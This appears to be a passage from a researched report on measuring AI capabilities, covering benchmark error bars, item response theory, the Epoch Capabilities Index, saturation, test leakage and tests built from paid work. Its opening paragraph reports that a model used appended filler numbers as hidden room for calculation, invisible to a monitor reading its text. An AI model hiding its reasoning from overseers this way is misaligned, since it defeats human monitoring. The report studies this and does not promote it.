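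The researchers also tried appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to the questions, and Astra's accuracy on the competition problems rose by another 12 points. Astra apparently used the extra text as room for calculation, but a developer who monitored the model by reading that text would have seen only the numbers. On one other benchmark, shorter strings of numbers made Astra less accurate.

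## How certain a score is and whether benchmarks measure different abilities

METR's estimates for the leading models are uncertain partly because it has so few long tasks. A benchmark with hundreds of items has the same problem to a smaller degree, because the same model would have scored a little higher or lower on a different set of items of the same kind.

### How much of a score is luck

The standard error of a score is the typical size of this difference. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, then:

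standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

Suppose a second model scores 77%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If the two models answered separate samples of items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points. The 3-point gap is then about 1.2 standard errors, so two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

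Usually, though, both models answer the same 500 items, and we can compare them item by item. Say that both solve 380 items and both fail 95. The first model also solves 20 that the second fails, and the second solves 5 that the first fails. With *w* items won and *l* lost:

standard error of the gap = √(*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)² / *n*) / *n*

This gives a standard error of 1.0 point, so the same 3-point gap is now about 3 standard errors. The 475 items on which the models agree don't help show which is better. If the models were equally good, the other 25 would be like coin tosses, and 25 tosses split 20 to 5 or more unevenly only about once in 250 tries.

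The gain from pairing depends on how often the models fail the same items. If their mistakes were unrelated, the first model alone would be right on about 92 items and the second alone on about 77, and the gap would again be about 1.2 standard errors. In practice, even unrelated models tend to fail the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends the paired comparison wherever it is feasible.

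Miller, who works at Anthropic, also warns about questions that come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, he calculated a standard error of 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he did not. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

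A model's answers also vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that a model's score can change between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, and asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

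Averaging several answers per question helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the noise from the choice of questions. For a benchmark of 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points with one answer per question and 1 to 2 points with averaging. Miller advises against the shortcut of making a model always give its most likely answer, because that can change the score. In one of his examples, it raises accuracy from 67% to 75%.

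Bean and colleagues' review found that few benchmark papers do any of this. Reported standard errors are typically 40 to 60% too small, according to a 2026 analysis by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Even a correct standard error covers only chance variation, not problems such as wrong answer keys, leaked questions and poor harnesses. It also assumes that the items are a random sample of some larger set, which is untrue of a test that keeps only the questions models fail.

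### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

A score of 80% on one test and 77% on another can't be compared directly, because one test may be harder. Item response theory, which Fithian used to re-analyse METR's tasks, deals with this by placing models and items on the same scale. In its one-parameter form, a model with ability *θ* faces an item with difficulty *b*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

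A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance. Take three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2:

| Model's ability | Easy item (−1) | Medium item (0) | Hard item (2) | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 12% | 1.35 |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 27% | 1.88 |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 2.33 |

Researchers see only which items each model solved, so they estimate the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely. A model that solves two of these three items gets an estimated ability of about 1.2. The estimate is the same whichever two it solves, because the one-parameter form uses only the number of correct answers.

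The two-parameter form adds a slope *a* for each item:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*θ* − *b*)))

An item with a steep slope separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. Suppose the hard item has a slope of 2 and the others have a slope of 1. A model that solves the easy and medium items still gets about 1.2, but one that solves the medium and hard items now gets about 2.1. Solving the hard item has become stronger evidence of ability than solving the easy one. (With only three items, of course, either estimate would be close to worthless.)

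Researchers can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks if enough other models were tested on both. The results of those other models show how much harder one benchmark is than the other.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks, treating each as if it were a single item with its own difficulty and slope. For a model with capability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*:

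expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The fit did not use release dates or computing power, yet the estimated capability of the leading models rose fairly steadily over time.

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since any scale of this kind is arbitrary, it sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the role of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the same scale:

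| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The effect of one more ECI point varies by benchmark. It multiplies the odds of success by about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and by about 1.08 on WeirdML. Comparing specific models makes the scale easier to interpret. In an edition of the index that covered 147 models, Epoch AI gave the original GPT-4 an ECI of 126. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition. GPT-5, which was 24 points higher, scored 87% on the practice AIME and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

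Another way to interpret the scale is to convert it into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion formula to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, somewhat longer than METR's own estimate from its first set of tasks. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon, but this may not continue.

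Small differences in ECI mean little. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), so their intervals overlap. The fitting method assumes that one number describes a model's ability on every benchmark, so the intervals don't show how well that number describes its ability in any one field.

### What a single number hides

Two models with the same index can have very different strengths. In the 147-model edition, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Falcon-40B both had an ECI of about 104, but Qwen scored 66% on GSM8K and Falcon scored 25%. Part of that difference may come from developers training their models with particular benchmarks in mind, a practice Epoch AI acknowledges can inflate the index.

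Some of the differences are systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which data vary most. It found one large dimension, general capability, and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second dimension are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

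Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models have done better at software than their general index predicts. Their weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics indices of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general indices. The software index is therefore a better guide than the general one for a company choosing a model to write software.

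The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Their collection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. This hardly matters if most benchmarks measure much the same thing, but if they measure different abilities, the index averages those abilities using weights that nobody chose deliberately.

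### Do differently named tests measure different things?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks measure different abilities. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured. Seventeen had capability labels, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", and 39 had safety labels, such as "bias" or "refusal" (declining harmful requests). They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings correlated. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

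If benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" describe different abilities, scores on two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a knowledge test. This comparison checks convergent and discriminant validity.

The researchers first dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48 for the analysis. On four of the dropped benchmarks, the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones. On the other four, the results depended on how models formatted their answers. For example, the researchers had told models to answer bAbI questions with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route such as "west north". 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

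Among these, capability tests with the same label correlated no more strongly than capability tests with different labels. Excluding summarization, the one capability that was distinct from the others, the difference between the average correlations was 0.00.

The researchers checked this with the one-parameter form of item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. Like Zhou and colleagues, they measured accuracy by how often an item that a model solved had a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed. Using separate abilities improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for pairs of a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and by 1.6 points for pairs of reasoning tests. The results therefore did not divide by whether a test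 was labelled reasoning or knowledge.

The method can detect separate abilities when they exist. Scores on tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) had an average correlation of −0.42, because models that refuse more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Allowing for separate abilities improved the predictions for these pairs by 6.2 points.

Safety tests with the same label agreed much less than capability tests did. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of refusal or bias tests had correlations near or below zero. Replacing one bias test with another could produce a very different ranking of the same models.

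The researchers tested models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, but none of the leading systems of 2026. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024, except that one check became inconclusive with fewer models. A bigger concern is that the researchers told models to answer most of the reasoning tests with only a letter or a final result. Models that reason in writing first might have shown a clearer difference between reasoning and knowledge. One of the reasoning tests also had only 30 items, so a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

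Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a slightly higher median correlation within categories (0.79) than between them (0.68). Epoch AI used different categories, models and test conditions, so its result doesn't contradict Desai and colleagues, but it is a reason not to treat their estimate of zero difference as exact.

### The effect of the answer format

Benchmark scores can also agree because the tests use the same answer format. Desai and colleagues examined the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which used multiple choice, free-form answers graded by exact matching, or free-form answers judged by a language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

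This comparison is weaker than it looks because format and label largely overlap in the sample. Language models judged all but one of the refusal tests and no other tests. The exception was a multiple-choice test, and its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests. This case is informative, but the estimate depends heavily on it.

The bias tests are better evidence. Several of them score race and gender separately. If they measured two distinct biases, the gender scores from two tests should agree more than the race and gender scores from one test. Instead, scores from the same test agreed more, and the average correlation was 0.72 higher within a test than between tests. A model's rank therefore depended mostly on the test and much less on the kind of bias.

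BBQ, a widely used bias test, may not measure bias when researchers score it by accuracy. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not say. A model might answer "John" because it stereotypes men as strong or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers of commercial models often report no other bias result, so an apparent fall in bias may only reflect better reasoning.

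Refusals can distort scores in a similar way. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model's low score reflects its refusals and is a poor measure of its knowledge.

### One general ability, poor tests or mixed concepts

In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence affected performance on all of them. The same explanation fits the capability benchmarks fairly well. Desai and colleagues did not remove the influence of general ability before comparing labels, so a much larger general ability could be hiding differences between reasoning and knowledge.

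Studies disagree on whether benchmarks measure different abilities. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 analysis found three separate factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another from the same year found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that lack variety.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. If researchers tested children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary would correlate strongly with running speed, because older children are better at both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives a similar warning about comparing models released years apart. The models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. The correlations therefore show that abilities have improved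 together under current training methods, but not that the abilities are the same or that a developer couldn't train a model to have one without the other.

If general ability explains most scores, a fifth reasoning test adds little to the first four. Evaluators would do better to track overall progress with an index and focus on behaviours that the index predicts badly. But whether a model crosses a threshold depends on the level it reaches, not its rank. Even if GSM8K and the practice AIME ranked models in the same order, GPT-4 would still have mastered GSM8K and failed the practice AIME. A developer that wants to know when a model can do a particular dangerous task still has to test it on that task.

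Poor test design is a better explanation of the BBQ result. It probably also explains part of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge, since a reasoning test can require many other abilities, as the civil-service questions in Zhou and colleagues' study did. Where test design is the cause, the distinction between abilities may be sound, and evaluators should repair the tests before they abandon it. They could measure each behaviour in at least two formats, and use each format for at least two behaviours, to separate the effects of behaviour and format that overlap in Desai and colleagues' sample. The makers of a new bias test could also run it on some of the 53 models and use the published results to check whether its rankings are closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests.

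To find out which explanation is right for reasoning and knowledge, Desai and colleagues suggest, as future work, subtracting what general ability predicts from each score. If the remainders for reasoning tests still correlate more with each other than with those for knowledge tests, the two abilities are distinct.

Safety tests may correlate weakly even if each test is sound, because the concept they measure may have several distinct parts. Doctors calculate a newborn's Apgar score by adding up marks for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Refusal may be a similar concept, because declining a plain request for malware is different from resisting a trick or recognising the same request in French. Evaluators measuring such a concept should list its parts and test each one. For a safety decision, they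 should also set a minimum score for each part, because an attacker needs only one kind of request that the model fails to refuse.

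## Saturation and leaked test questions

Even a well-made test stops separating the best models once they all score near the top. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score a model could get. If the leading models tie far below that score, the benchmark has only *stagnated*. Neither definition depends on human performance, because models can exceed it and still differ from one another.

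Stagnation can end. The slides for a conference talk by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of ARC-AGI-1, on which reasoning models eventually pulled ahead of other models. On a saturated benchmark, by contrast, a better model has no room to score higher.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top scores cluster. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and *m* is the effective number of items, then:

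*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √((*s*₁ × (1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅ × (1 − *s*₅)) / *m*)

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap between the two models, measured in standard errors. The index is 1 if the models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call an index below 0.3 low or very low, an index of at least 0.7 but below 0.9 high, and an index of 0.9 or above very high.

The researchers set *m* to the square root of the number of items, so a 400-item test counts as if it had 20 items. They did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and without the square root the biggest ones would almost never count as saturated.

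Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 92%. With the discount, the standard error of the gap is 7.8 percentage points, *R* is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which is high. Without the discount, the standard error is 1.7 points, *R* is 1.7 and the index is 0.05, which is low. (Even then the gap falls short of the 1.96 standard errors that researchers usually require.)

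The researchers' own examples are just as sensitive. The last column of this table applies their formula without the discount:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index | Index without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
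| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

When the researchers removed the discount, only 18.3% of the study's 60 benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although their order hardly changed. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how crowded they are at the top, but any count of saturated benchmarks depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of discount. The discount also seems too severe. Miller found that DROP's 9,622 grouped questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, while the discount would count them as 98.

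The index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation either. Akhtar and colleagues rarely know a benchmark's true ceiling, so they use the best score so far, which always puts the best model at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its leading models scored only about 79%, and the researchers describe that as stagnation.

### Which benchmarks saturate

With the discount, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index. All were text-only, and most were widely used. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated by this measure, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size predicted saturation most consistently when the researchers analysed all the properties together.

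The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. If the 400-item test above had 1,600 items and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.86 to 0.74. This is reasonable because a larger test separates models better, but it doesn't show that large tests stay difficult for longer.

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping test questions private, and they list the benefit as a debunked myth in their slides. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the risk of saturation, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily produce that difference.

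Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. They also tended to be newer than crowdsourced ones, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of expert authorship from that of age. ARC-AGI, one of their examples of a durable benchmark, is now nearly saturated. According to OpenAI, the best models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

### How quickly the scores rose

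Four of the reasoning benchmarks described earlier have filled up at different speeds:

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | Original problems |
| | Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original problems |
| | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original problems, larger token limit |
| | Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original problems, larger token limit |
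| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected problems |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | Official harness, original scoring |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard harness |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
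| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Around the start of 2026 | Best model | About 38% | Estimate (see below) |
| | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | With tools |

Two changes make Tier 4 scores harder to compare over time. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit per problem tenfold because models kept running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. That page gives the scores for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the score for GPT-5 Pro. The June 2026 corrections left 41 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Part of the jump from 38% to 97.6% is therefore due to these corrections.

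Astra's score corresponds to 40 of those 41 problems. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" Tier 4, but by Akhtar and colleagues' definition one model at the top is not enough. The five models in OpenAI's comparison range from 73.2% to 97.6%, which gives an index of about 0.18. Tier 4 could still separate those five, but a better model could beat Astra's score by only one problem. LLM Reference, a website that collects scores, has since listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 100%, citing Epoch AI's data.

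Scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% within about 16 months of its release. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto predicted from the trend that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 7.8% at the time.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring has changed as well as its harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players, with no credit for beating it. The current rule is more generous, with its median baseline and 15% bonus, but it explains little of the rise from 0.37% to 62.7% because the early models finished hardly any levels.

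The standard error that Akhtar and colleagues report for Humanity's Last Exam implies a top score of about 38% when they collected their data. The later 65.0%, from OpenAI's comparison table, is for a model with tools, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. If experts disagree with the answer key on 15% of the questions, as the organisers estimated, a perfect candidate would score about 85%. The leading model may therefore be about 20 points below the highest achievable score, rather than 35.

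### How questions leak and how to tell

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes published test questions, solutions and discussions of both. Researchers can also leak private questions by typing them into a commercial chatbot whose developer trains on conversations. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Balloccu and others, which estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark items.

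The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Usually only the developer can do this, and a simple text search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can instead hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. If the model reproduces the exact wording of a wrong multiple-choice option, it has probably seen the question, because it could not have worked out that wording by reasoning. In another 2024 study that Akhtar and colleagues cite, GPT-4 and Claude did suspiciously well at filling in these gaps.

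A third method compares items that could have leaked with similar items that could not. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, but OpenAI was concerned that the models had read about these flaws in training. It built another version using flaws from June to August 2026, and the scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the drop can't be attributed to leakage alone, but it does show that Astra's perfect score was a poor guide to its performance on new flaws.

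FrontierMath allows a similar comparison because OpenAI, which funded it, has 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the first three tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

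Neither difference was statistically significant. These results give no sign that OpenAI trained on the answers, but they are weak evidence that it didn't. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the check on the first three tiers would usually miss a leak that raised scores by less than about 15 percentage points.

### Training for a known format

A developer can also raise a score without leaked questions by training a model on similar tasks, as with the earlier ARC puzzles. This is like a student practising on old exam papers rather than cheating by seeing this year's paper in advance. Such practice helps with every question of that kind, including private ones that nobody outside the test-maker has seen, whereas a leak helps only with the leaked questions and close variants.

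Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC Prize published the format of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize attributes the model's 30.2% score to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. There is no evidence that Anthropic used the actual games.

The article cites Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, on which Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on that genre of game, but his results can't establish how Anthropic trained the model. Better reasoning and practice could both have contributed to Opus 5's gains, and a couple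 of games on one person's benchmark are too little evidence to tell how much each did.

Whether such practice distorts a score depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If a company wants a model that repairs Python programs, practice on Python repairs builds the ability it wants. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how well a model learns something new, so practice on similar games distorts its scores. This could also help explain why Akhtar and colleagues saw no benefit from private questions, since models can still practise the format when the questions are secret.

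### Harder, newer or unsolved questions

Writing harder questions is the usual response to saturation, but it has become expensive. In an Epoch AI podcast, the host says benchmarks now cost millions of dollars to build. Tom Adamczewski, who helped make FrontierMath Erdős, describes a cheaper way to raise the difficulty. In his benchmark MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy it can run any number of times. The tasks range from small utilities to programs of about 100,000 lines, and he could in principle add much larger ones.

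Models had mastered many of the early MirrorCode tasks before the benchmark's release. The hardest task they had definitely completed was rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. He did not know whether a larger token budget would let models finish the rest of the tasks. MirrorCode can stay difficult for longer than a fixed set of small tasks, but it tests only work that somebody has specified exactly.

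Replacing old questions with new ones protects against leaks, but scores can still bunch near the top because models have practiced on similar questions or have really improved. LiveBench gets regular updates, and its top models were still almost tied. New questions also make scores from different dates harder to compare, unless the test-maker runs some older models on them too.

Benchmarks made of unsolved problems avoid leaked answers and leave more room for improvement (the best score on FrontierMath Erdős was 3%). But they suit only fields where somebody can check a solution, and the supply shrinks as problems get solved.

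Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test-makers decide in advance when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. A sensible rule might remove a benchmark from comparisons of leading models once a paired statistical test can no longer separate the top five, and require a check of the answer key at the same time. It could still be useful for comparing smaller, cheaper models. Without a rule, people tend to keep citing an outdated benchmark until someone audits it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and Reuel warn that lists of benchmarks written into regulations are especially likely to become outdated because governments update them slowly.

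### Is it bad for a test to expire?

The host of the Epoch AI podcast worries that most benchmarks saturate within months and the best within a year or two, so a team could spend six months building one that is obsolete on release. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, replies that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He argues that even if models score 100% on a test the day it is released, the test is informative because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. To avoid wasting months, he suggests first releasing a small, difficult sample to see how models do.

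He also thinks careful work can make a test last. Experts wrote and cross-checked the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test from late 2023. He says models took two years to saturate it, even though reasoning models arrived during that time.

Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation is good news if the test is valid, since it means models have learned to do the task. Burnham's argument is convincing under that condition, but "the task" has to mean only the kind of problem the test samples. Astra has practically solved Tier 4, which consists of hard problems whose answers a program can check, but its low score on FrontierMath Erdős shows that it has not solved research mathematics.

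Saturation is a bigger problem for someone who needs to know that a model *can't* do something. A near-perfect score shows that a model is at least as capable as the test requires, but not how much more capable it is. METR ran into this when the leading models became too capable for its longest tasks to measure. If a developer sets a safety threshold above the hardest items in its test, a model that scores 100% may be just below the threshold or far past it. The developer needs harder tests before models reach that point, even if those tests will be out of date within a year.

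## Whether benchmark scores predict useful work

A model that does well on a sound, unsaturated benchmark can do the kind of task the benchmark contains. Employers pay for many other kinds of work, so the score is useful to them only if models with higher scores also do better at that work. Researchers can check this by giving models real jobs or by studying people who already use them. The evidence so far suggests that models with higher scores do more useful work, but scores on automatically graded tasks exaggerate how much of a job a model can do alone.

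### Why easily graded tasks may overstate ability

Suppose a test asks an agent to make a function run in under a second without breaking anything. The agent knows exactly what it has to do, has all the files it needs, and can check within a minute whether it has succeeded. An employee who hears that customers find the website slow has to work out which page they mean, whether another team's code is causing the problem, and whether fixing it is worth delaying other work. It may take weeks to learn whether the customers are happier.

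Most benchmarks, including METR's, resemble the first task, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements.

Models get the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark, because those tasks also suit reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can judge each attempt quickly. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

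Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found signs of this pattern. Progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that setting. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

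Automatic grading can also understate ability, as when a SWE-bench test rejects a good patch. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated METR's longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear instructions. Models did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. A program could score even the messiest of these tasks, so the finding may not extend to work that needs a human judge.

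### METR's tests of judgement

The expanded suite that Kinniment and colleagues described in November 2026 includes some work of that sort. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

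Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement because the designer has to decide what to measure, which tasks represent it and how a model might cheat. A model can write a plausible plan, with a grader and a list of tasks, that no researcher would spend a month building. But whether a plan counts as useful depends on how demanding the judges are. Researchers reject most of their own ideas too, so the result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals the same judges would accept without knowing who wrote them.

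The philosophy task is stronger evidence of a gap because it includes a direct comparison with humans, though philosophers often disagree about what makes an argument good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime critic of AI evaluations, welcomed METR's move towards creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short. He said much more work was needed. Two tasks can show that models that code well may have poor judgement, but not how quickly that judgement is improving.

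### Tests made from paid work

A benchmark can also take its tasks from paid work and have human experts grade the results. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. These occupations account for a large share of total wages and involve mostly computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Another professional from the same occupation compares a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

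In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

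| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts in 44 occupations | Freelancers' completed projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Score | Share of comparisons the model wins or ties | Share of projects a client would accept |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
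| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

These results are from autumn 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. By that December, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2. But in the GPT-5 row, the same model's scores on the two tests differ by a factor of more than 20.

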